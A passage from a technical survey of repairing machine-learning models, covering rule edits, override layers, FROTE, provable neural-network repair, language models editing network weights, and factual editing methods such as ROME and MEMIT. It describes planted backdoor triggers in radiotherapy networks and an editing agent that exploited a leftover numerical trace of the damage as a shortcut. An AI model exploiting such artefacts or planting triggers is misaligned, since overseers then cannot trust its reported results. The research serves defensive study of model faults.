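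Retraining can also erase a manual edit. If the operators lower far-poor's conclusion to 0.83 and somebody later fits the model to the original records, the conclusion returns to 2.0. Fixing it at 0.83 during training isn't enough either, because the other conclusions shift to compensate. Near-poor, previously the most cautious rule, doubles its allowed speed from 0.5 to 1.0, while far-good rises from 3.0 to 3.5 and near-good falls to 0.79. The limit in the reported case then climbs back to 1.20. To keep the repair, the operators have to correct the records as well, or constrain training to meet the required limit.

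### Overriding a classifier with edited rules

*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) describes an override program, called an overlay, for classifiers that are too complex to edit. An explainer generates readable rules that approximate the classifier's decisions. When a user edits one of these rules, the overlay stores the old and new versions and leaves the classifier unchanged.

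In one example, a bank approves loans for applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree. The bank then lowers the age limit to 26. If a 28-year-old who meets the other two conditions applies, the classifier may refuse the loan because it learned from decisions made under the old policy. The overlay detects that the applicant satisfies only the new rule, changes the age to 31 and runs the classifier again. If the classifier now approves the loan, age caused the refusal, and the overlay approves the original application. If the classifier still refuses, something else in the application is responsible, and the refusal stands.

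The researchers call this a soft constraint. The overlay can also impose a hard constraint, which applies the user's decision regardless of the classifier's output. A hard constraint suits a legal requirement, but the user's rule must then cover everything that matters to the decision.

Daly and colleagues tested both versions on four public datasets, covering tic-tac-toe positions, bank marketing calls, breast tumours and banknotes. The classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight. The researchers simulated users with rules that a program had learned from the complete data, including the test cases, so the simulated users had more information than real ones would.

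In the first experiment, the classifier started with a fifth of the data and was due for retraining each time another fifth arrived. Between retrainings, the soft version was more accurate than the classifier alone, and it usually beat the hard version too. The exception was tic-tac-toe, where applying the rules directly worked best because a few rules determine who has won.

When the researchers stopped retraining the overlay's classifier, the overlay lost little on the banknote data, but on tic-tac-toe a retrained classifier overtook the soft version after its first update.

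The last experiment started with a much weaker classifier, trained on 2% of the data. The researchers compared the overlay with active learning, in which a person labels the cases where the classifier's predictions are least certain and the classifier retrains on them. Active learning soon overtook the soft version, because changing an applicant's age doesn't help if the classifier has barely learned how age affects the decision. The hard version soon overtook active learning, because a rule can apply to many cases at once and a label applies to only one.

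### Letting a program find the correction

A program can also search for the override. In *Efficient Constrained Graph Search for Post-hoc Error Correction in Binary Classifiers*, Xu looks for a short list of threshold conditions that separates a classifier's false alarms from its correct ones. When a new alarm satisfies every condition on the list, the override cancels it.

The search keeps several promising conditions at each step, because the best first condition doesn't always lead to the best list. It also lets early versions cancel more correct alarms than the final limit allows, and tightens the limit as it adds conditions. In the largest test, a classifier had raised 1,884 false alarms, and Xu allowed the override to cancel at most 3% of the correct alarms.

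| Conditions in the rule | False alarms removed | Correct alarms lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 820 (43.5%) | 259 (14.2%) |
| 2 | 607 (32.2%) | 178 (9.8%) |
| 3 | 330 (17.5%) | 51 (2.8%) |

Only the three-condition rule met the limit. It removed about six false alarms for every correct alarm it lost, compared with about three for the single condition. The search took nine seconds on a laptop. The paper's abstract gives a much better figure, 90% of false alarms removed for 5% of correct ones lost, but that figure comes from an illustration with 31 alarms.

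That illustration also shows why somebody should read the rule before using it. The rule's only condition is a threshold on salary, and cancelling alarms based on people's salaries may be unfair or illegal, however well the threshold separates the errors.

### Training on examples made from a rule

Overrides accumulate. As Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *FROTE*, point out, a classifier with many patches becomes hard to maintain, and each patch can delay its decisions. Their team, which included Daly, developed a method for building the user's rule into the classifier itself. FROTE generates training examples that follow the rule, then retrains:

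1. The user states a rule, such as "IF age is below 29 AND income is above 150,000, THEN approve". If the user permits it, the program relabels or deletes existing examples that contradict the rule.
2. The program selects existing examples that satisfy the rule's condition. If there are too few, it temporarily drops part of the condition to find similar ones.
3. It creates new examples by blending each selected example with one of its five nearest neighbours. A new example's age, for instance, falls somewhere between the two original ages.
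4. It adjusts the new examples where necessary so that they satisfy the full condition, and gives them the rule's label.
5. It retrains the classifier with the new examples. It keeps them only if they improve a score that gives equal weight to following the rule and to performance on examples the rule doesn't cover.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has tried 200 batches or reached its limit on new examples, which in most tests was half the size of the original data.

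Alkan and colleagues tested FROTE on eight public datasets with three types of classifier. They made the rules by randomly altering the explainer's rules, for example by reversing a comparison. Each rule covered between 5% and 25% of the data. Adding the new examples improved the results on every dataset, even compared with relabelling the old examples and retraining. The improvement was greatest when the rule covered none of the original training examples, since there was then nothing to relabel.

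They also compared FROTE with the overlay. The table shows the change in a score that ranges from 0 to 1 and combines agreement with the rules where they apply and performance elsewhere. Each range in the table covers the three types of classifier.

| Method | Breast tumours | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay, soft | −0.008 to +0.006 | −0.017 to +0.001 |
| Overlay, hard | −0.237 to −0.207 | −0.158 to −0.150 |
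| FROTE | +0.030 to +0.041 | +0.009 to +0.014 |

The hard overlay followed the rules more closely than the soft one, but it did very badly on cases outside them. A likely reason is that the overlay applies an edited rule both to cases that satisfy it and to cases that satisfied only the original version. If the user changes "over 26" to "over 30", the overlay also reverses the decision for people aged 27 to 30. The user wants this when making a small change to a threshold, but when a comparison is reversed at random, the overlay can change the decision for a large group that the user never meant to affect.

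The comparison favours FROTE, because the overlay's designers meant it for small adjustments to rules that are already roughly right. Within the rules' coverage, the score also measures only how closely the classifier follows the altered rules. Nobody checked whether those rules were sensible, and a classifier that closely follows a bad rule scores well.

In the researchers' main comparisons, FROTE caused no significant loss of performance outside the rules' coverage, and sometimes produced a small gain. But they found that past a certain point, adding examples generally does more harm outside the rule's coverage than good within it. That point depends on the data and the classifier, so the user can't know it in advance.

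### Putting edited rules back into a network

Hasan Davulcu's group at Arizona State University proposes a loop that combines rule edits with retraining. According to the university's *AI and the new golden rule*, the group's software translates a model's hidden decision process into simple rules. People correct the rules or add exceptions, and the model retrains on the corrections. They then extract the rules again to look for further mistakes.

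The loop can fail if the extracted rules don't match the model, or if the retrained model doesn't adopt the exception, just as the robot barely responded to one corrected record. The university's article gives no test results for either problem. The 85% reduction in toxic output it reports is for a separate tool that trains models on more balanced language.

The group's paper *Beyond the Black Box* (Trivedi, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) covers the translation between a network's outputs and logical patterns. The researchers demonstrated it by analysing 1.3 million tweets about energy. This is evidence that the software can process a large body of text, but testing the repair loop would require adding an exception, retraining, and counting the cases this corrected and the cases it broke.

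Extracting the rules is hard. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, describe progress as limited even for the simplest networks. One way to avoid this problem is to build the network out of rules from the start. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) uses nodes that correspond to logical rules, and includes a proof that a rule translated back into a node's weights gives the same true-or-false result as the written rule. An edited rule can therefore be put straight into the network without retraining, but only in networks of this design.

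### Choosing another model that is just as accurate

Retraining can produce several models to choose from. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and researchers call these models the Rashomon set. If one of them lacks the fault, the team can switch to it.

The robot example shows how such models arise. Suppose all the robot's recorded drives took place at visibility 8 or better and were spread evenly over the range of distances. Lowering far-poor's conclusion from 2.0 to 0.83 would change the limit on those drives by only 0.06 on average, though it changes the limit in the reported case by 0.56. If the recorded speeds vary by more than 0.06 for other reasons, the operators can hardly tell the two models apart from the data, but they can do so from what they know about fog.

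To choose a model this way, the team decides how much accuracy it is willing to lose. It then generates models within that tolerance, discards those that fail the target cases and compares the rest on the control cases. For small decision trees, a program can list every tree within the tolerance. For larger models, the team can only generate a sample, which may not include a suitable model.

Two of the medical studies discussed earlier suggest that developers can often choose among models that perform about equally well. Raising the risk that the pneumonia model assigned to patients over 100 barely changed its overall accuracy. In the intensive-care study, leaving out the paired terms gave as good an AUC as hours of expert review. Neither study searched systematically for alternatives, so they don't show how often an equally accurate model without a given fault exists.

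A model can also look free of a fault it still has. In the inhaler example, choosing the model with a positive asthma score would not have changed any predictions. So the team has to compare outputs on the target cases as well as read the rules.

Two equally accurate models can still make different decisions. If each is right in 90% of cases and their errors don't overlap, they disagree in 20% of cases. Switching models to correct one fault may therefore change many unrelated decisions.

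### Which repair suits which fault

| | Rule edit | Override | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | The reported case, plus cases for testing | The same, or many labelled errors if a program searches for the rule | The training data, with the fault corrected |
| Time to make | Minutes | Minutes, once the override software is in place | Seconds for the robot, but up to 200 training runs for FROTE |
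| Reach | Inputs where the edited rule is active | Inputs that the override's conditions cover | Hard to predict without testing |
| Side effects | Easy to calculate in a simple rule base | Limited to inputs that the override covers | Possible anywhere |
| Review | Read the changed rule and those it interacts with | Read the added rule | Compare two whole models |
| Durability | Retraining on the old data can erase it | It survives retraining, but may no longer be needed | It lasts while the corrected data stay in use |

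An edit or an override is better than retraining for an urgent fault in a few known situations. An edit is suitable if people can read the model's rules and have identified the faulty one; otherwise, an override is more suitable. Retraining is too slow for an emergency if the team first has to collect or relabel data, and it can cause side effects in situations very different from those where the fault occurs.

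Retraining is better when errors occur across many rules or when conditions have changed everywhere, provided that the data contain the right answers. If every recorded drive in fog was too fast, retraining on more such drives will only teach the model the same fault. The same is true of the hospital records that made asthma look protective, so experts have to correct that error themselves.

A team can also use an override until a retrained model is ready. Daly and colleagues suggest watching how often the soft and hard versions disagree, because growing disagreement may mean that the classifier no longer fits current policy and needs retraining. They also suggest turning the override into a constraint on the next training run.

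The robot's operators could start by capping the speed at 1.0 whenever an obstacle is within 6 metres and visibility is 3 or less. This meets their requirement immediately, but at visibility 3 the limit drops abruptly from 1.64 to 1.0 when the robot comes within 6 metres of an obstacle, so they need to check that it can brake smoothly. They can then retrain the model with corrected records and a term for middle distances. Before removing the cap, they should test the new model with the cap switched off, because the cap would hide any failure in the cases they are trying to correct.

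## Repairing the weights of a small neural network

If the delivery robot's speed limit came from a neural network, its operators would have no far-poor rule to change. A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the result. A common function, ReLU, leaves positive results unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a unit is either on or off for a given input.

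Unlike a rule's conclusion, a weight has no stated meaning, and it takes part in every decision for which its unit is on.

### Why a weight is harder to edit

A weight also helps to determine when its unit is on. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, show the difficulty with a tiny network. When its input x is zero or more, its output is

y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

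The output falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at −1. Doubling the weight on x in the second unit turns that unit into ReLU(2x − 1), which is twice as steep but also switches on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1. At x = 0.75, where the unit used to be off, the output changes from −0.75 to −0.25.

In a fuzzy model, separate numbers control these two effects, but changing a network's weight can switch units on or off at the inputs that need correcting, and the output then follows a different formula. Finding a repair is NP-hard even when only one layer may change, so no known method is fast on every large network. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier program ran for days on an aircraft network and could repair only three inputs.

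### Fixing the pattern of active units

They solve this by making two copies of the network. One copy keeps the original weights and determines which units are on for each input. The other calculates the output using that on-off pattern, and the repair changes only this copy. With the pattern fixed, the output depends linearly on the weights of any one layer, just as a fuzzy model's output depends linearly on its conclusions.

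Suppose the tiny network should give between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, where it gives −0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5, where it gives −1. Let p be the change in the first unit's weight, q the change in the second unit's weight and r the change in the second unit's bias. Then

new output at 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5p

new output at 1.5 = −1 − 1.5p + 1.5q + r

The repair is now a linear program, meaning a search for the smallest changes that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Standard software solves such problems quickly. The smallest total change here is p = 0.6, q = 1.13 and r = 0, which gives −0.8 and −0.2. The same changes would fail in the original, single network, because the second unit would switch on at x = 0.47 and the output at x = 0.5 would be −0.73.

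The software either finds the smallest change to the chosen layer that works or proves that no change to that layer can. It can also guarantee a repair for infinitely many inputs, because a ReLU network is linear within any region where the on-off pattern stays the same. If the outputs at the region's corners are acceptable, all the outputs in between are too.

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared this method with fine-tuning on three tasks. The first network classified photographs, and its repair set contained 752 of a kind that such networks often misclassify. The second read handwritten digits and had to recognise 100 of them at every level of fog from none to heavy. The third advised pilots on avoiding collisions. The table gives results for the layer whose repair did the least harm on other inputs and, where the researchers tried two fine-tuning settings, for the better setting.

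| Task | Method | Effect on similar faulty inputs | Effect on inputs outside the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Provable repair | Not measured | Accuracy down 5.3 points |
| Photographs | Fine-tuning | Not measured | Accuracy down 13.4 points |
| Foggy digits | Provable repair | Accuracy up 42.9 points | Accuracy down 2.4 points |
| Foggy digits | Fine-tuning | Accuracy up 60.0 points | Accuracy down 3.2 points |
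| Aircraft | Provable repair | 5,176 of 5,466 corrected | 0 of 5,466 broken |
| Aircraft | Fine-tuning | 5,250 of 5,466 corrected | 650 of 5,466 broken |

Provable repair had fewer side effects every time, but fine-tuning had wider reach in both tasks where reach was measured. Fine-tuning's results also depended heavily on its settings. With the other setting, it lowered the digit network's accuracy on clear digits by 31.4 points.

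Provable repair takes more computation for larger layers and for regions of higher dimension. The linear program has one unknown for every weight in the layer, so layers that take a whole image as input need a lot of computation to repair. If the repair has to cover a region, the software must also find every piece of it with its own on-off pattern. The expected number of pieces grows roughly as the number of units raised to the power of the region's dimension. For 300 units, that is about 90,000 in two dimensions and more than two trillion in five. The aircraft network has five inputs, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten flat slices of the faulty region, and their guarantee covers only those slices. They also had to edit the last layer, because the software proved that no other layer could be repaired on its own.

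### Patches, and repairs without a second copy

Using two copies can make the output jump. In the tiny network, the repaired output goes from −1.60 to −0.47 at x = 1, where the second unit switches on.

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, avoid the jump by leaving the original weights unchanged and adding a small patch network. The patch adds a linear correction inside the faulty region, which fades quickly to zero outside it. They prove that if the correction fades steeply enough, the patch changes nothing in regions that don't touch the faulty one and can't make a correct neighbouring region incorrect.

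Patches corrected 100 digits that a network had misread, raising its accuracy on 10,000 test images from 98.0% to 99.0%. The 100 digits came from those test images, so correcting them accounts for the whole gain. The patches had almost no side effects, and there is no sign that they corrected any other digit. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method lowered the accuracy to 96.1%, and fine-tuning lowered it to 81.9%.

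Each patch also makes the network larger. In a simplified aircraft network with about 3,000 parameters (weights and biases), each patch added 66 more on average. Repairing all 87 faulty regions therefore added about 5,700 parameters, nearly twice the original number.

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, repair a network without a second copy or a patch. They add inequalities that keep each unit in its original on or off state at the inputs under repair, and they also let the biases in later layers change. In the tiny network, raising the second unit's weight to 1.73 and lowering the output by a constant 0.3 meets both targets without a jump. The total change is 1.03, compared with 1.73 for the two-copy repair. But the output at x = 0 also falls from 0 to −0.3, a side effect that the larger edit didn't have. The extra inequalities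 can also rule out a repair that would work by switching a unit on or off.

More recent programs extend provable repair to other networks and requirements. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) repairs larger image classifiers, and *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) edits networks that judge the sentiment of a text. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang et al., 2025) addresses security threats such as backdoors. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) constrains how steeply the output responds to each input. The robot's operators could use such a constraint to stop an unsteady visibility reading from making the speed vary.

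A repair can be small in total and still change thousands of weights slightly. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers the stricter problem of whether changing at most k parameters can make a network correct throughout a region. If the new values come from a finite list, this problem belongs to a class that includes all of NP and probably harder problems. The paper also notes that repair programs usually search over continuous values and then round the result. Rounding changes the weights after the software has proved the repair, so the rounded network needs another check.

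### Language models that edit weights

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that a language model could read and edit a network's weights directly, a method they called weight-space programming. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), which replicates their work, one of their networks drove a simulated car into a ramp, where it stalled. Takehi's team gave the network's 171,664 weights to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which changed 3.5% of them in a single reply. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

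Astra could also write a network from scratch. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes one with 20,486 weights that scored 517 on a version of the game Breakout. A network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of training.

Weights are harder to read in larger networks. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a test in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. In Takehi and colleagues' own work, Astra couldn't tell from the weights which of two copies of a 270-million-parameter language model had been trained to agree with its user.

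### Repairing radiotherapy networks

A car that reaches its goal shows that an edit worked, but not whether the language model found the fault or what else it changed. Nusrat and Nusrat planted the faults in their radiotherapy networks themselves, so they could check each diagnosis as well as each repair. Their main networks have eight inputs, two layers of 16 units and 433 parameters. Each network decides whether a request can go to automated planning or must go to a specialist. A written protocol requires a specialist if any of four rules applies:

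- **Cap:** the dose that the target region should receive is higher than the maximum allowed there.
- **Mandible:** so much of the jawbone lies inside the target region that it would exceed its own dose limit.
- **Cord:** the dose limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy permits.
- **Missing structure:** the request sets a goal for a structure that is missing from the patient's data.

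The researchers hid a rule by arranging the training data so that the rule applied only when another rule did too. A network could then get every training case right without using that rule. They shifted a threshold by labelling the data with an outdated cord rule that allowed a shortfall of up to 3 gray (Gy), the unit of dose. They also planted a hidden trigger that sent requests with a missing structure to automated planning if the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

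The researchers trained three networks with each fault and three without any. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's language model, received the protocol and the weights as text, with no data and no way to run code. It had to determine whether each network followed the protocol, describe any failures and propose the smallest edit that would correct them. The researchers tested the results on about 420,000 requests.

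| Planted fault | Networks in which Opus found it | Parameters changed in each network | Correct decisions broken in each network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap rule hidden | 3 of 3 | 3, 3, 39 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mandible rule hidden | 3 of 3 | 21, 24, 53 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Cord rule hidden | 3 of 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Missing-structure rule hidden | 3 of 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Cord threshold shifted | 3 of 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 18, 0 |
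| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1,181, 0, 0 |
| None | – | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2,018 |

Opus identified the broken rule in 16 of the 18 faulty networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of 3 parameters. Fourteen of the repairs broke no correct decisions in the tests. The other two caused the networks to send a few extra requests to a specialist, which is the safer kind of error.

Opus wasn't just guessing from the protocol. When the researchers withheld the weights and asked three times for its best guess, it chose the mandible rule each time and predicted the opposite of the error they had planted.

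The threshold repairs are the easiest to follow. Suppose a unit has a weight w on the lowest cord dose that the anatomy permits, a weight −w on the cord limit, and a bias b. The network divides doses by 10, so the unit switches on when

w × (lowest dose − limit) / 10 + b > 0

If w is positive, the unit responds only when the shortfall exceeds −10b/w. For example, with w = 2 and b = −0.5, the unit ignores any shortfall up to 2.5 Gy, and setting b to zero corrects this. Opus repaired the real networks by changing the biases of one to three such units, which is much like moving a threshold in a crisp rule.

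When the hidden rule was the mandible rule, the network had never learned it, so Opus had nothing to adjust. In four pilot networks with this fault, Opus in effect wrote a new IF-THEN rule using units that were mostly idle. One unit detected too much jawbone in the target region, another detected that the planned dose was above the jawbone's limit, and a unit in the next layer switched on only when both of those units were on.

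### The same networks after fine-tuning

Nusrat and Nusrat also fine-tuned every faulty network on 200,000 requests labelled according to the protocol. The row for Opus covers only its 16 successful repairs.

| Method | Networks repaired | Parameters changed | Correct decisions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits by Opus | 16 of 18 | 1 to 53 | 0 to 18, median 0 |
| Fine-tuning with a constant step size | 18 of 18 | 378 to 431 | 0 to 2,538, median 32 |
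| Fine-tuning on the original training schedule | 18 of 18 | 432 or 433 | 0 to 114, median 3 |

Fine-tuning on the original training schedule took about 3 seconds, repaired even the networks with triggers and usually broke very little. If labels are available and only behaviour matters, it is hard to find a better method. In this study, a program could label any request by applying the protocol. The labelled requests also included the kind that each network got wrong, so training could target the fault.

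The advantage of the edits is that people can review them. A physicist can read three changed parameters and know that the other 430 are unchanged. Fine-tuning didn't find such small repairs when the researchers restricted it to the units Opus had edited in the pilot networks. It learned nothing from the nearly idle units, because a unit that is off has no gradient. With active units, the best run caught 78% of the requests the network had missed, but training also changed at least 128 other decisions.

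### Where the edits failed

Opus missed two of the three triggers. It reported that one of the two affected networks followed the protocol. For the other, it had used up its budget when the researchers asked for a final answer, and it named the mandible rule as the fault, although that rule was working. Its edit changed one parameter, left the trigger in place and broke 1,181 correct decisions. The edited network sent all of those requests to automated planning when they needed a specialist.

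Opus also had trouble with healthy networks. It examined five, including two from the pilot. It cleared two within its budget and a third only tentatively, and it never reached a verdict on the fourth. It wrongly reported a fault in the fifth, and its edit broke 2,018 correct decisions. In the four pilot networks with a hidden mandible rule, it also overlooked a second fault that the researchers hadn't intended. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, these networks sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time.

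Some successful repairs worked only in high-precision arithmetic. Opus had written weights as large as 20 million, but a common 16-bit number format can't hold anything above 65,504. Every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed when the researchers ran the network in 16 bits, a problem that testing in the original format would not have revealed. In most of these networks the score became undefined, so no request reached a specialist.

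Simpler methods that don't use a language model also found the hidden rules and shifted thresholds. A network that ignores a rule tends to have weak weights on that rule's inputs, and measuring those weights identified every hidden rule. The switch-on formula identified every shifted threshold. The researchers chose both statistics knowing what kinds of fault to expect, whereas Opus had to work that out.

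Testing was even better at detecting faults. Running all 21 networks against the protocol took 0.4 seconds and separated every faulty network from every healthy one, including those with triggers. Opus usually took minutes to tens of minutes per network. It therefore makes sense to find faults by testing and to use a language model, if at all, to explain and repair them.

### Repairing the fault or compensating for it

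In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly (2026) damaged two much larger models that answer questions about images, one with 256 million parameters and the other with 450 million. The damage included multiplying some rows of weights by unknown factors and adding noise to other weights. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra could read all the weights, run code and test a limited number of edits, but it couldn't use gradients. It raised the smaller model's accuracy from 38.5% to 83.9%, about the same as before the damage.

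The agent had found a shortcut in the extra digits that only the damaged weights had. The original weights were 16-bit numbers, but Aluguvelly had calculated the damage in 32 bits. Rounding removed those digits without changing the damaged model's answer to any test question, but five of six attempts on the smaller model then produced no edit. A real fault may not leave such a trace, so anyone testing a weight-editing agent should also test it without one.

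The agent did better on the rounded weights when a sentence in the prompt suggested a useful statistic. Aluguvelly compared these edits with two kinds of gradient training on six damaged copies of the smaller model. The training could change only the matrix containing the rescaled rows.

| Method | Gain in accuracy | Weights changed | Rescaling damage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a hint | 19.7 points | About 1.75 million | 84% |
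| Training with low-rank changes (LoRA) | 25.3 points | 7.08 million | None |
| Training the whole matrix | 36.5 points | 7.08 million | None |

The last column shows how much closer each edit brought the matrix to its undamaged values. Training gave better answers, but it did so by compensating for the damage. Those changes could become a fault if somebody later corrected the damaged rows. The agent's edit was larger than any of the radiotherapy repairs, but it was still easy to describe, because it divided certain rows by certain factors.

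### Whether small repairs need a readable model

The radiotherapy repairs show that uninterpretable models can have small repairs too. Gradient training can also produce small edits if designed to. In *A Bias in Disguise*, a 2026 paper on a small language model that gets stuck in loops, training produced a repair that changed 1,398 weights, while Astra's edit to the same model changed 131,072.

A small edit isn't necessarily safe, though. Opus corrected a hidden missing-structure rule in one network by changing one parameter, but its one-parameter change to another network broke 1,181 decisions. The robot's operators could work out an edit's effects from the shares. For a network, they would need extensive tests or a verification program, which can prove that a small network follows an exact specification or find an input where it doesn't.

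The radiotherapy networks were also unusually close to rule-based models. Their inputs had names, their protocol had four exact rules, and every hidden rule and shifted threshold was visible in single units. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that a few lines of code could have screened the requests without a network. Nobody can write such a protocol for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, so a person reviewing three changed weights in a pedestrian-recognition network would have much less to compare them with.

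## Editing a language model

Nobody can write a complete protocol for a language model, because people use it for requests that nobody listed in advance. Much of the research on editing these models therefore starts with a single fact, which is easier to specify. For example, if a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", researchers change some of its weights until it answers "Paris", then check what else has changed. They often choose a false target so that when the model gives the target answer, it must come from the edit and not from its earlier training.

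### A layer as a memory

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats part of a middle layer as a memory. At the last token of a name such as "Space Needle", this part computes a list of numbers k, called the key. A weight matrix W turns the key into another list, the value v = Wk, which carries information about the subject to later layers. The paper's method, ROME, changes W so that the same key produces a new value, v*.

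Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give the update in its simplest form:

ΔW = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The edit changes each weight in a row of W in proportion to the matching number in the key. The robot's correction likewise changed each rule's conclusion in proportion to that rule's share, so the key corresponds to the shares and a row of W to the conclusions. Both edits make the smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, that gives the required output for one input.

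ROME itself uses a refined version:

ΔW = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer produces when the model processes a sample of Wikipedia. With C in the formula, ROME makes the weight change that least disturbs the layer's outputs for the sampled text, rather than the smallest weight change.

The same formula works on the delivery robot if its 121 recorded drives replace Wikipedia.

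| | Before (m/s) | Spread by share | ROME's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| near and poor | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| near and good | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| far and poor | 2.00 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| far and good | 3.00 | 2.81 | 3.20 |
| Limit at d = 6, v = 2 | 1.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROME's formula avoids the negative speed, but it raises the limit on a clear day with an open path to 3.2. Retraining on 58 copies of the corrected record also raised that limit, but by half as much. With more and more copies, retraining would converge to ROME's edit.

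The robot's operators can see that 0.48 is the far-poor rule's share and decide whether that rule should change, but the numbers in a network's key have no such labels. Nobody can write down the value for "Paris" either, so ROME uses gradient descent to find v*, a list of numbers that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted for the layer's output, while keeping the model's description of what the Space Needle is roughly the same.

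### Editing many facts

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, edits many together and spreads the changes over several layers. As Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, present it, MEMIT looks for the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

K₁ contains the keys of the facts to edit, V₁ contains their new values, and K₀ contains keys for knowledge that should stay the same. The first term measures the error on the new facts and the second measures how much the edit disturbs the preserved knowledge, so the result is a compromise between them.

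Fang and colleagues' own method, AlphaEdit, is designed to avoid the compromise. It estimates K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and finds the directions in which those keys have almost no component, which together form the null space. It then allows changes only in those directions. If the sampled keys had no component at all in them, the layer's output for every sampled fact would stay exactly the same. AlphaEdit also penalises changes to facts it edited earlier.

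This wouldn't work on the robot, because its recorded drives use all four rules in every combination and leave no unused direction for an edit. A language model's keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves more room for unused directions. But in practice AlphaEdit also has to accept directions that the sampled keys use slightly. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that AlphaEdit's guarantee is therefore only approximate, and that small disturbances build up over successive edits.

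### Testing an edited fact

Researchers usually score these edits on whether they succeed, whether they carry over to paraphrases and whether they leave unrelated facts unchanged. These correspond to the reliability, generality and locality scores described earlier. In the Space Needle example, "Where is the Space Needle?" is a target case and a question about another Seattle landmark is a control case. Meng and colleagues chose control cases whose subjects share the old answer because those are the facts an edit is most likely to change by mistake.

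High scores on these tests can be misleading. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 questions from three public datasets and edited models to correct their wrong answers. They scored each edit twice, once with the method common in earlier research and once by letting the model write its own answer, which another language model judged. The table gives the success rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

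| Method | Single edit, earlier scoring | Single edit, free answer | After 1,000 successive edits, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0% | 56.0% | 22.9% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

WISE and GRACE store edits in an added memory and leave the original weights unchanged. For single edits across three models and six methods, the average success rate was about 96% under the earlier scoring but 39% when the models answered freely.

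The earlier scoring helped the models in two ways. The test program gave a model the correct preceding tokens as it answered, so one wrong token couldn't lead to others. It also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. When Yang and colleagues removed the cut-off, ROME's success on a sample of 3,000 questions fell from 95% to 48%. Many edited models gave the right answer and then kept writing. One repeated Wilhelm Röntgen's name over and over, and another answered "April 1st" and added that the day ended at noon on April 2nd.

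The results that made ROME well known need the same caution. In 2022, Meng and colleagues reported 100% success on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, and 96% on paraphrases. The model was right on 75% of the related control prompts, compared with 78% before the edit and only 40% after ordinary fine-tuning. But an edit counted as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, which doesn't guarantee that the model would write a correct answer.

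### What else should follow from a new fact

If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is also in France, and its tickets are sold in euros. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. A person who learned the new location would infer them, but a weight edit may not produce them. Meng and colleagues found that even the reverse statement needs its own edit, since changing where the Space Needle is does not change which landmark the model names for Seattle.

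Some consequences of an edit have no right answer. Seattle built the Space Needle for the 1962 World's Fair. If an edit places the tower in Paris, the model could say that Paris hosted the fair, that somebody moved the tower, or that Seattle built it in another country. Real updates leave gaps too, since learning that a company has a new chief executive doesn't reveal what happened to the old one. Testers have to decide which consequences count before they can score them, just as the robot's operators had to state how far their complaint extended.

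An edited model may make up details that fit the edit but don't follow from it. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that its output placed the physicist Pierre Curie in the field of medicine, it generated the claim that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

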